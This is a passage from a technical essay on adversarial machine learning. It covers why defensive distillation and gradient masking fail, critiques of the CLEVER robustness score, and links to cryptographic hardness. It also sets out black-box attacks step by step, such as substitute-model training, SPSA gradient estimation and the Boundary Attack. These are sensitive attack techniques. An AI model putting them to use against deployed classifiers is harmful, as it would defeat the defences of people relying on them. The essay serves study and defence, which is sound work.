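where yᵢ is 1 for the label used in the loss and 0 for every other class. The derivative is simply probability minus label.

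An untargeted attack computes the loss with the true label. As the training temperature rises, a distilled network's probability for the true class approaches 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit approaches 1 − 1 = 0. A targeted attack computes the loss with the target label instead. The target's probability approaches 0, so the derivative with respect to its logit approaches 0 − 1 = −1. Katzir and Elovici concluded that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks but inherently unsuited to stopping targeted ones.

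### Two logits, 0 and 30

Suppose a distilled network with two classes gives the wrong class a logit of 0 and the true class a logit of 30. The wrong class's probability is 1/(1 + e³⁰), or about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the true class has the rest. Computers usually run neural networks in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so they store the true class's probability as exactly 1.

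| Derivative of the loss | Exact value | In 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, true-class logit | −9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |
| Untargeted, wrong-class logit | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Targeted, true-class logit | 1 − 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 |
| Targeted, wrong-class logit | −1 + 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −1 |

The untargeted derivative for the true class has rounded to zero. The derivative for the wrong class is still nonzero here, because 32-bit numbers can be as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵, but it also rounds to zero once the gap between the logits exceeds about 104. Gaps this large are common in networks distilled at T = 100, where Carlini and Wagner found that the probabilities of the wrong classes rounded to zero for most images.

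In exact arithmetic, nothing has vanished. Write p for the wrong class's probability and d for the gradient of the wrong logit minus the gradient of the true logit, both with respect to the pixels. The two input gradients are then

untargeted: ∇ₓL = p · d

targeted: ∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · d

The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the targeted one is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times longer. An untargeted attack adds its gradient and a targeted attack subtracts its own, so both move the image along d. The fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's length, so it would produce the same image either way. Katzir and Elovici were therefore right to expect the two attacks to be equivalent, and the results differed because of rounding.

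Dividing both logits by 30 gives 0 and 1, and the wrong class's probability becomes 0.27. The untargeted derivative with respect to the original wrong-class logit is then 0.27/30, or about 0.009, which any computer can represent. The division does not change the label the network gives any image, so an adversarial example found this way also fools the network as deployed.

Carlini and Wagner could not explain one of their results. They reported that the division repaired L-BFGS, the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used, but that distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign method. A usable gradient doesn't guarantee that one long step will succeed, and on their ordinary MNIST network a targeted single step reached a randomly chosen label only 42% of the time. This may partly explain the resistance, but it doesn't explain why Ross and Doshi-Velez succeeded with a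 single targeted step.

### Whether the target matters

Katzir and Elovici supported their explanation with the incorrect claim that Carlini and Wagner's attack is targeted "by nature" and has no untargeted variant. Carlini and Wagner concentrated on targeted attacks, but explained in a footnote that an attacker can get an untargeted one by trying every target and keeping the closest result. In their ImageNet experiments, untargeted attacks with all three versions succeeded on every image, with an average Euclidean change of 0.32, against 0.96 for a random target. They also report results for the easiest target for each image on distilled networks, where the attack again never failed. The attack can also be made untargeted directly, just by changing f to compare the true class's logit with the highest of the others.

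There is a simpler objection to calling distillation effective against untargeted attacks. Distillation stops certain untargeted procedures, but if targeted procedures still work, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can use one of those instead.

JSMA is also a problem for the argument, because it is targeted and yet fails. Katzir and Elovici treated it as an exception. In their account, JSMA looks for one pixel that lowers the true class's probability and another that raises the target's, and distillation removes the gradient needed to find the first. But in their two-class network the probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives, which both contain the factor p(1 − p), are equal and opposite. The gradient for raising the target's probability is therefore exactly as small as the gradient for lowering the true class's.

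The targeted sign method still has a usable gradient because the usual loss contains a logarithm. Differentiating log p divides p(1 − p) by p and leaves 1 − p, which is close to 1 when p is small. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already suggested this as a possible reason for the very large gradients they saw for the wrong classes. JSMA differentiates the probabilities without taking a logarithm, so the small factor p(1 − p) remains.

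L-BFGS is another exception that Katzir and Elovici did not discuss. It is also targeted, but Carlini and Wagner found that it stalled on distilled networks because its gradient was zero. The software may have rounded the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. A program that computes P − y directly would have returned −1. Whether an attack works on a distilled network therefore depends more on which function the attacker differentiates and how the computer evaluates it than on whether the attack is targeted.

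### From the target label to the ability to learn

Katzir and Elovici drew their main conclusion from the derivative of −1. They began with three facts about training. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so a network could learn equally well if the classes were in a different order. The loss is zero for a perfect answer and grows with the error. Training from random weights needs a strong gradient when the error is large and a weak one when it is small.

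They argued that, for the network, a targeted attack is like the start of retraining with shuffled labels. The attacker labels a picture of a 7 as a 1. The network's answer is badly wrong by that label, so the loss produces a strong gradient, as it would in training. Blocking that gradient would therefore mean "losing the network's ability to learn". Katzir and Elovici kept this conclusion in the journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (2021), and called it an impossible trade-off.

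The argument is partly correct, since it works against defences that act on the loss or the softmax while the network is still learning. The weight gradient and the input gradient both contain the factor ∂L/∂z, which is P − y. A defender who made this factor vanish for every wrong answer during training would also prevent the network from correcting its mistakes.

A defender can remove the last factor of the input gradient without blocking the weight gradient, so the argument does not extend to the whole input gradient. Suppose a preprocessor g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and a model with a single weight computes z = w · g(x). For a pixel of 0.52, g(x) is 0.5. The derivative of z with respect to w is 0.5, so the weight can learn. The derivative with respect to x is zero, because a slight change to the pixel does not change the rounded value.

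A network can learn without a usable input gradient. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained a digit classifier behind locally linear embedding. A separate objection is that an attacker may still be able to replace the missing derivative with an approximation.

Stopping an attack does not require stopping the gradient, though Katzir and Elovici also treated the two as the same thing. In the 100-pixel model, the gradient is fully visible and the model can still learn. Yet with a budget of 0.04 per pixel, the best possible attack lowers the score only from 0.5 to 0.1, so the label stays correct.

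Someone who retrains a network on shuffled labels can change the weights as much as necessary, but an attacker can change each pixel only as much as the budget allows. So even if a strong gradient gives the attacker a direction, there may be no change within the budget that produces a wrong label. Adversarial training leaves the gradient intact and aims to keep wrong labels outside the budget.

Removing the gradient would not be enough either, because adversarial examples made on other models also fool distilled networks. Katzir and Elovici themselves discussed these transfer attacks.

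### Impairing learning after training

Their paper ends by proposing to train the network first, then obstruct its ability to learn without harming its accuracy. This weakens the supposed trade-off, because a network in use usually doesn't need to keep learning. If a defender can safely remove that ability after training, they can block targeted attacks without losing anything they still want.

However, a white-box attacker has the weights, so the attacker can make a private copy of the network and remove anything the defender added at the output after training. Defensive distillation is an example. Its gradient vanishes only when the defender changes the temperature from T to 1, and the attacker can change it back.

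Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested a method close to the proposal on text classifiers. They trained a language model to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, then lowered the softmax temperature so far that the model gave one answer almost all the probability for every review. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 88.96%. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

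To get around the defence, the experimenters then chose a new temperature that made the model's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary reviews. They ran TextFooler on this rescaled copy and gave the resulting texts to the unaltered model, whose accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The adversarial texts had existed all along, because the defence had not changed any labels.

Raising the temperature during training, by contrast, made a network modestly more robust. Raina and colleagues trained a single network at T = 200, without distillation, and rescaled its confidence before testing. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one percentage point. Rescaling cancels the effect of the logits' overall size, so the gain must come from some other change in the weights. They left a rigorous explanation to future work.

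## The objection that hiding a gradient leaves the errors in place

Lowering the temperature did not stop Raina and colleagues' adversarial texts from working, because it did not change the predicted labels. In a February 2017 blog post, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot had already made the same point as a general objection to gradient blocking, arguing that a defence can remove the gradient without correcting any errors.

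### A classifier that reports only its top label

Goodfellow and Papernot imagine running a classifier in two modes. In the first, it returns a probability for each class, such as 99.9% aeroplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the picture shifts these numbers slightly, and the gradient shows which changes make "cat" more likely. In the second mode, it returns only the most likely class. A tiny change then leaves the answer at "aeroplane", so the derivative is zero and the attacker no longer knows how to change the picture. But both modes label exactly the same pictures as cats, so the errors remain and the attacker just has "fewer clues" about where they are.

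The definition of an adversarial example leads to the same conclusion. It depends only on the size of the change and the label the model gives, so two classifiers that agree on every label have the same adversarial examples, even if one has a useful gradient everywhere and the other has none.

The argument is exact only for defences that leave every label unchanged, such as reporting the top label or changing the temperature. A preprocessor changes some labels, so it may remove some errors and create others. The thought experiment therefore shows that a vanished gradient is no evidence that the errors have vanished, but it doesn't prove that every gradient-blocking defence is worthless.

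Reporting only the top label also does little to delay an attacker. Anyone who holds the weights can recompute the probabilities. An attacker without the weights can often succeed with a transfer attack from their own smooth model. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that the defence is not adaptive, because an attacker who learns of it can switch methods.

The name for this kind of defence, "gradient masking", comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), which used it for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a defender who replaces a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier has no gradient to follow, but earlier researchers had fooled it with adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of it. Papernot and colleagues saw a more general flaw, which is that hiding the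 directions in which a model is sensitive cannot stop an attacker from finding them by other means.

They also applied the term to defensive distillation, which four of the six had helped to invent. In their view, distillation flattens the model very close to each training image, but images slightly further away still get wrong labels. Based on their transfer attacks, they put adversarial training with perturbations that are too small in the same category. They recommended defending against changes of a definite size instead of infinitesimal ones.

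### The staircase function

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how little a defender has to change to make the gradient disappear. The method uses a staircase function,

h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

which rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, the only effect on a model is to reduce the precision of its input to 8 bits, which is all that ordinary image files hold. But h is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere: a pixel value chosen at random has no chance of landing exactly on a jump. If g is an undefended network, the combined model g(h(x)) behaves almost exactly like g and has no usable input gradient.

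Rounding does the same to the 100-pixel model. Suppose the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before the model multiplies it by its weight. Rounding doesn't change the original image, whose pixels are 0.55 and 0.45, so it still scores 0.5. A slight change to any pixel rounds back to the old value, so all 100 derivatives are zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore returns the image unchanged, and so does projected gradient descent from the same starting point. But the attacked image, in which the two groups of pixels swap values, also consists of multiples of 0.05, so rounding doesn't change it either and it still scores −0.5.

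Rounding does affect smaller budgets. A pixel has to move more than 0.025 before it rounds to the next multiple, and one such step in every pixel brings the score only to 0. To push the score below 0, the attacker now needs a budget just over 0.075, up from just over 0.05 without rounding. Rounding has the opposite effect on an image whose score starts at 0.4, although the gradient is zero for both images. The budget needed per pixel falls from just over 0.04 to just over 0.025, because rounding enlarges each change to 0.05, which brings the score to −0.1.

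### A robustness score that relies on gradients

Goodfellow criticised CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). An attack can show only that some change of a certain size fools a model, and a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. A security guarantee requires a size below which no change fools the model, and CLEVER estimates that size.

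Let m be the margin by which the correct class's logit exceeds a rival's. If the margin can fall by at most L for each unit of change to the input, then no change smaller than m/L can make the rival win. L is called the Lipschitz constant. To estimate it, CLEVER picks random points within a distance R of the image, measures the size of the margin's gradient at each, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima. The score is

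min( m / L̂ , R )

where L̂ is the resulting estimate of L.

Under a maximum-change budget, the size of a gradient is measured by the sum of its absolute values. For the 100-pixel model without rounding, that is 100 × 0.1 = 10. With the score of 0.5 as the margin, CLEVER returns 0.5/10 = 0.05, which is the exact answer. With rounding, every gradient it samples is zero, so the ratio grows without limit and CLEVER returns R. An evaluator who had set R to 0.3 would conclude that no change below 0.3 per pixel could flip the label, although a change of 0.1 does.

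CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow also considered a staircase with steep ramps in place of the jumps. As the ramps get narrower and steeper, a fixed number of samples is less likely to land on one. The true Lipschitz constant also grows, so the correct value of m/L shrinks towards zero while CLEVER still returns R.

Goodfellow expected similar failures to happen by accident. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps, and rounding can reduce the gradient of a saturated unit in a network to zero. CLEVER does not detect when this happens, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

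Weng and colleagues replied six months later in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They intended CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input, and who can therefore apply the rounding on the forward pass and ignore it on the backward pass to get the gradient of the network behind it. They tried this on 100 ImageNet photographs. The average scores fell by 22% to 28%, depending on the rival class, when they reduced the colours from 8 bits to 3, and by 19% to 22% when they compressed the photographs as JPEG files. They concluded that neither transformation in itself makes the network more robust.

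Both sides therefore agree that the staircase hides the gradient and adds no robustness. Weng and colleagues considered Goodfellow's concerns resolved, but their remedy works only when the evaluator knows what is masking the gradient. It also doesn't restore the guarantee. For the image that scores 0.4 in the rounded 100-pixel model, the corrected CLEVER score is 0.4/10 = 0.04, but changing each pixel by just over 0.025 flips the label.

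### The dispute over obscurity

Wang and colleagues had accused other defenders of relying on security through obscurity, and critics said the same of gradient masking. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), grouped gradient masking with measures that hide information from an attacker, such as refusing access to the classifier or randomising its outputs.

That description doesn't fit the design of Wang, Guo and colleagues, which keeps nothing secret. In *Building Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks without Security through Obscurity* (2016), a revision of their December paper, they accept obscurity as one layer of a defence but never as the only one.

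Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the word a different meaning. They write L(θ) for the true adversarial risk, the average loss when an ideal attacker finds the worst permitted change to every input, and L̂(θ, f) for the risk measured with a particular attack f. The model's obscurity to that attack is

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

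If the loss counts errors, the obscurity is the robust accuracy the attack measures minus the true robust accuracy. For the rounded 100-pixel image with a budget of 0.1, the fast gradient sign method gives a robust accuracy of 100%, while the true figure is 0%, so the obscurity is at its maximum. The location of the errors stays hidden even though the defender has published everything.

Wang and colleagues come close to conceding this objection. They criticise adversarial training and distillation for hiding the region where adversarial examples lie, but write that their own transformation can "stash away the space of adversarial manipulations". They say their design differs from those defences because knowing the algorithm doesn't help the attacker find the region.

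To support this, the revised paper adds the white-box tests that the December experiments lacked. The attacker trains an auxiliary model with the defence's own method and uses it to make adversarial examples. On MNIST, with the fast gradient sign method, the model defended with locally linear embedding (LLE) classified 97.02% of these examples correctly, compared with about 34% for both adversarial training and distillation. The paper also considers an attacker who replaces LLE with a differentiable approximation, and reports that this attacker fails too.

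The LLE model classified a higher percentage correctly under the white-box attack than when the attacker did not know the defence (95.25%). The other two attacks on MNIST show the same pattern. Extra knowledge cannot make the best available attack weaker, because the attacker can ignore it. The higher accuracy therefore suggests that the white-box attack was a poor one, so the model's true robust accuracy is unknown.

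A model can be obscure even when its gradient is available. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoiser, a differentiable network that cleans an image before a classifier receives it, which had won a competition for defences. They first repeated its inventors' transfer attack, using examples made on the undefended classifier, and the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. They then ran projected gradient descent, an ordinary gradient attack, through the denoiser and classifier together. This found errors the transfer attack had missed, and accuracy fell to 0%.

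Errors that an attacker can't find are also hidden from the defender. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues prefer models they call transparent, meaning that some efficient attack finds most of their errors. Without such an attack, a researcher can't tell whether a defence did well because it is strong or because the test was weak, and an operator can't find out before deployment whether the model might fail disastrously. Adversarial training would also suffer, because it constantly needs new adversarial examples, and finding them without a gradient is orders of magnitude slower. Athalye and colleagues similarly urged researchers not to rely on methods that stop only gradient descent.

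### The reply from cryptography

Supporters of gradient blocking can reasonably reply that cryptography also relies on searches that are possible but take too much computation. An attacker could read an encrypted message by trying every key, but with a 128-bit key this would take about 10²² years at a billion keys a second. Nobody calls the cipher broken just because the right key exists. If adversarial examples were as hard to find, they might do no harm, particularly since random changes seldom produce them. Goodfellow and Papernot observed that defenders seem to have the advantage in cryptography, and left open whether machine learning could reach the same position.

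Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that for some learning tasks there is a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool with small changes to the input, but that no efficient attacker can. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Their construction can start from any classifier h that has adversarial examples, and it uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for a message, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. Each input in the new task consists of the original input x, a short signature of x, and the public key. An error-correcting code lets the classifier recover the public key even after someone has altered many of its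 bits. Every input gets a fresh pair of keys.

The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns h(x), and otherwise it rejects the input. An attacker who replaces x with an adversarial x′ has to forge a valid signature for x′. Replacing the public key with one of the attacker's own would mean changing more bits than the budget allows. Changing only the signature leaves x, and therefore the label, as it was.

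If h makes errors on a share α of ordinary inputs, an efficient attacker succeeds with probability at most negligibly above α. But an attacker with unlimited computing power can find x′ and then try every possible signature until one passes. Signatures are short, so the total change is still small.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. To keep the signatures short, it also assumes that reversing some of these functions takes exponential time. Cryptographers widely believe such assumptions but have not proved them.

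Garg and colleagues built another task for settings where a classifier must always give an answer, such as reading a traffic sign. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs labelled 0 carry many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid copy. To change the answer from 1 to 0, an attacker would have to spoil every valid copy, which takes more changes than the attacker is allowed. Changing it from 0 to 1 would require forging a signature. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong half the time, which is no better than chance.

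These tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues left open whether natural ones such as image classification allow anything similar. In their main construction, the signature only prevents someone from altering an input after it was signed, and does not help h to recognise x′. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign changes the scene before any camera could sign the picture. The guarantee also depends on the attacker's budget. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an attacker free to submit an entirely new input could sign an adversarial picture with their own key, and the classifier would accept it.

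### Why a non-differentiable layer gives no such guarantee

Garg and colleagues limit how much computation the attacker can do but allow any method, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker uses derivatives. Removing the derivative defeats attackers of the second kind, but it doesn't establish how much work any other attacker would need.

The signature construction also comes with a reduction, a proof that any efficient attack on the classifier can be turned into an efficient way to forge signatures in a scheme that cryptographers have good reason to trust. A rounding function has no comparable proof. An attacker can find an adversarial example for the rounded 100-pixel model just by reading the signs of its 100 published weights.

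Wang and colleagues' argument that inverting LLE is NP-hard does not fill this gap, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases, and security requires the cases an attacker meets to be hard. Garg and colleagues proved a converse that makes this requirement explicit. Suppose that small adversarial changes exist noticeably more often than efficient attackers can find them, and that the data can be sampled and the budget checked efficiently. Then some efficient algorithm must generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find except with negligible probability.

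The proof expresses the search for an adversarial example as a formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples, then combines many such formulas into a harder problem. So a defender who says that errors exist but attackers can't find them is also claiming that some problem is hard in the typical case, whether or not they can name the problem.

Even real cryptographic hardness can leave a network's errors in place. Wang and colleagues consider applying a hash function such as MD5, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. They say this would meet both of their technical requirements, and so stop attackers from making adversarial examples, but would ruin the network's accuracy. It would not stop attackers either. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated hash, so a ten-class network's answer would be little better than a guess. About nine such changes in ten would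 produce a wrong label, without the attacker having to invert the hash.

### Hardness on the attacker's side

Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Garg and colleagues describe work by Bubeck and colleagues and by Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan on tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn it. They also describe a result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showing that hardness cannot help the defender in one setting. If an input's components are statistically independent and the attack budget limits how many can change, an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of them.

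Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask what happens when one side has much more computing power than the other. They measure computing power by the size of the circuit a party can run, and they do not restrict attackers to small changes. The defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and may keep secret a string that the rule uses. The attacker must produce inputs that the defender mostly gets wrong and cannot tell from natural ones.

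They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S, a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is a trillion, √S is a million. They consider either result good news, because defenders either have a defence to use or know that looking for one with those resources is pointless. They also use public-key encryption to construct a task on which the attack exists, so cryptography can hide correct answers from a defender as well as errors from an attacker.

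The numerical guarantees are loose. At one setting, the attack needs to cause errors on only 10% of its inputs. The defence counts as successful if it makes errors on at most 25% of an attacker's inputs, or if it flags them at a rate that differs from the rate for natural inputs by as little as 5 in 100,000. The theorem also doesn't determine whether the attacker or the defender succeeds on photographs.

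## Attacks that do without the model's gradient

No theorem establishes how hard it is to find adversarial photographs, so researchers have had to measure it. The case for blocking the gradient rested on the assumptions that practical attackers must differentiate the target's loss and that finding adversarial inputs any other way takes too much effort. Researchers have since tested both assumptions with several attacks that never use the target's gradient. Some of these attacks compute a gradient on a different model, and others only submit inputs to the target and read its answers. They need anywhere from less than one query per adversarial image to more than a million.

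### Training a substitute on the target's labels

Papernot and colleagues, who coined the term "gradient masking", designed an attack for someone who sees only the label that the target gives to each input. The attacker doesn't know the target's design, weights or training data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task. This network is the substitute.
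3. Submit the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. Create new inputs in places where the substitute's answer changes quickly, and return to step 3.
6. After several rounds, run an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute and submit the results to the target.

Step 5 keeps the number of queries down. For each image x that the target labels k, the attacker adds a second image

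x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_k(x))

where F_k is the substitute's output for class k and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The set of images doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new inputs with random noise, but substitutes trained that way failed to learn.

Wang and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might train a similar model and use its gradient instead. This gradient comes from the attacker's own network, so the defender can't remove it by changing the target's derivatives. The defence stops this attack only if examples made on the substitute fail to transfer to the target.

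Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted classifiers for its customers, and got back a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 digits, they trained a substitute that reached only 81.20% accuracy, yet 84.24% of the fast-gradient examples they made on it fooled MetaMind's classifier at ε = 0.3. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits they had drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, was only 67.00% accurate, but 78.72% of its examples fooled the classifier.

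Researchers attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google by training a logistic regression as a substitute for each, using 800 queries per substitute. Each substitute then produced 10,000 adversarial images, about a dozen per query. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of its set and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

These were undefended classifiers of handwritten digits, and a budget of 0.3 leaves visible marks on the picture. The results therefore show that an attacker can succeed without the target's gradient on an easy task, but they are weak evidence about photographs.

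The attack also worked on targets that have no useful gradient. A neural-network substitute matched 81.83% of a nearest-neighbour classifier's labels, about the same as for a logistic regression (82.17%), which has a gradient everywhere. It matched only 62.75% of a decision tree's labels, perhaps because a tree's outputs change in jumps.

Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to distilled networks, whose gradients nearly vanish when the defender resets the temperature. The networks resisted the direct attack, but the same method succeeded through a substitute model at all three distillation temperatures they tried. They suggested that this worked because the substitute had not been distilled and so still had the gradients the attack needs.

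Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. Against a digit classifier trained on fast-gradient examples with a budget of 0.15, a direct attack with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 10.12% of images, and an attack through a substitute with the same budget succeeded on 38.54%. Raising the training budget to 0.3 reduced these rates to 0.91% and 1.31%. A defence can therefore reduce transfer, but the classifier that did so here had learned to withstand changes as large as the attacker's.

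### Models that resist direct attack better than transferred examples

Against the first of those adversarially trained classifiers, the attack surprisingly worked better with a substitute's gradient than with the classifier's own. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in large ImageNet classifiers and explained how it arises.

They studied two network designs, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on single-step attacks. Their test attack took one signed step towards the least likely label, with a budget of 16/256. The table gives the percentage of images that each network got wrong. The transferred examples are the most successful of those made on four other networks.

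| Network | No attack | Direct step | Transferred step | Direct step after a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 |

The direct step did far more damage than the transferred one on the ordinary networks, but less on the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training would seem to have removed almost all the vulnerability if the direct step were the only test.

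Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that single-step adversarial training can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no change within the budget raises the loss much. Or the loss can become so curved around each training image that a single gradient step misses the changes that would raise it. Both satisfy the training objective equally well, because the adversarial examples used in training are made with the network's own gradient.

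Several measurements suggest that adversarial training had left Inception v3 with a gradient that pointed in a poor direction for attacks. Examples made with this gradient were weaker even against the ordinary version of the network, causing 36.4% errors, compared with 43.8% for the best transferred examples. The gradient had not vanished, since its average length was 0.17, up from 0.10 in the ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues escaped the curved region around each input by spending half the perturbation budget on a random step before computing the gradient, which raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a gradient step did.

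The networks are fully differentiable, and nobody intended to block their gradients. A defence meant to remove errors can therefore mask gradients by accident.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples used in training from other networks whose weights are fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those examples, so distorting its own gradient no longer helps as much. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4% on Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% on Inception-ResNet v2. However, the direct single-step attack caused more errors than before, 43.3% on Inception v3 and 26.0% on Inception-ResNet v2. Stronger direct attacks still succeeded about as often as against ordinary adversarial training.

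*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) described adversarial examples that fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average. The examples were made jointly on four undefended networks, using no knowledge of the defences. Transfer had seemed a manageable threat in 2017, when the Inception-ResNet model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a competition between defences. Attackers in that competition could not query their targets, and the model labelled 95.3% of the attacked images correctly.

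Transfer attacks can still fail. Uesato and colleagues observe that even a perfect attack on the substitute may produce an image that the target labels correctly, unless the two models are known to be similar. An attacker who can query the target avoids this uncertainty by searching for adversarial images on the target itself.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the target returns a score for each class. The attacker can then measure a derivative without calculating it, by moving one pixel a distance δ and seeing how much the score changes:

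∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + δeᵢ) − f(x) ) / δ

Here f is the score under attack, and eᵢ is a change of 1 to pixel i alone. This formula is called a finite difference.

In the 100-pixel model with rounding, every derivative is zero, and so is every finite difference with a step of 0.001. But if the attacker moves a pixel by 0.05, it reaches the next rounded value and the score changes by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The direction of the change gives the sign of that pixel's weight. Despite the rounding, the attacker can find every sign with 101 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel, and then take the full step of 0.1 that lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5.

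A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so measuring them one by one would take that many queries for each gradient. Uesato and colleagues instead used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from the 1990s that moves all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a list v of random +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and computes

g = ( f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ) / (2δ) · v

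This estimate is very noisy because each pixel's effect is mixed with the effects of all the others. The attacker averages the estimates from many random lists, steps against the average to lower the correct label's margin, projects the result back into the budget and repeats.

A rough average is enough. In the 100-pixel model, 70 random lists (140 queries) would give the right sign for about 80 pixels. A full step in those directions lowers the score to about −0.1, which flips the label. SPSA needs at least as many queries as the pixel-by-pixel method on this small model, but it did much better on photographs. With 2,048 estimates for each step, it reduced an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 2%, while a method that measured individual pixels left it at 43%.

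The number of model evaluations needed depends on the image size. On CIFAR-10, SPSA brought an undefended network below 5% accuracy within 2,048 evaluations per image. In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues put reliability ahead of efficiency and allowed up to 100 steps with 8,192 estimates each, or more than 800,000 estimates for the images that were hardest to attack. Many attacks finished within ten steps.

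Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on two defences that ordinary gradient attacks could not defeat. One compressed each ImageNet photograph as a JPEG file before classifying it. It kept 15% accuracy against transferred examples, and SPSA reduced this to 0% with a budget of two brightness levels. The other, PixelDefend, uses a generative model of natural images to move each input towards a more probable image, and its gradient vanishes over the many steps this takes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight levels, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against transferred examples and about 10% against SPSA, although they were able to test only 100 images.

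They also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained network that, as far as they could tell, had no hidden gradient. Projected gradient descent left it with 47% accuracy and SPSA with 51%. Only 0.2% of images resisted the gradient attack but not SPSA. SPSA found many more errors than the gradient attack only where the gradient was unusable, which suggests that it is not simply a stronger attack.

Some of the masking can still affect estimated gradients. If the loss is flat or misleading over the whole distance δ, a finite difference will be near zero or misleading too.

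### Searching with labels alone

A defender may respond by withholding the scores, as in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that an attacker needs only the model's predicted labels. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, whereas most attacks start from the original and look for an error nearby.

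1. Start with an image that the target already gets wrong. Random noise will usually do, and for a targeted attack any picture of the target class will.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original.
3. Take a smaller step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the target still gets it wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat until no step towards the original succeeds.

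The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and gets steadily closer to the original. The attack adjusts its step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed. At that rate, the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step.

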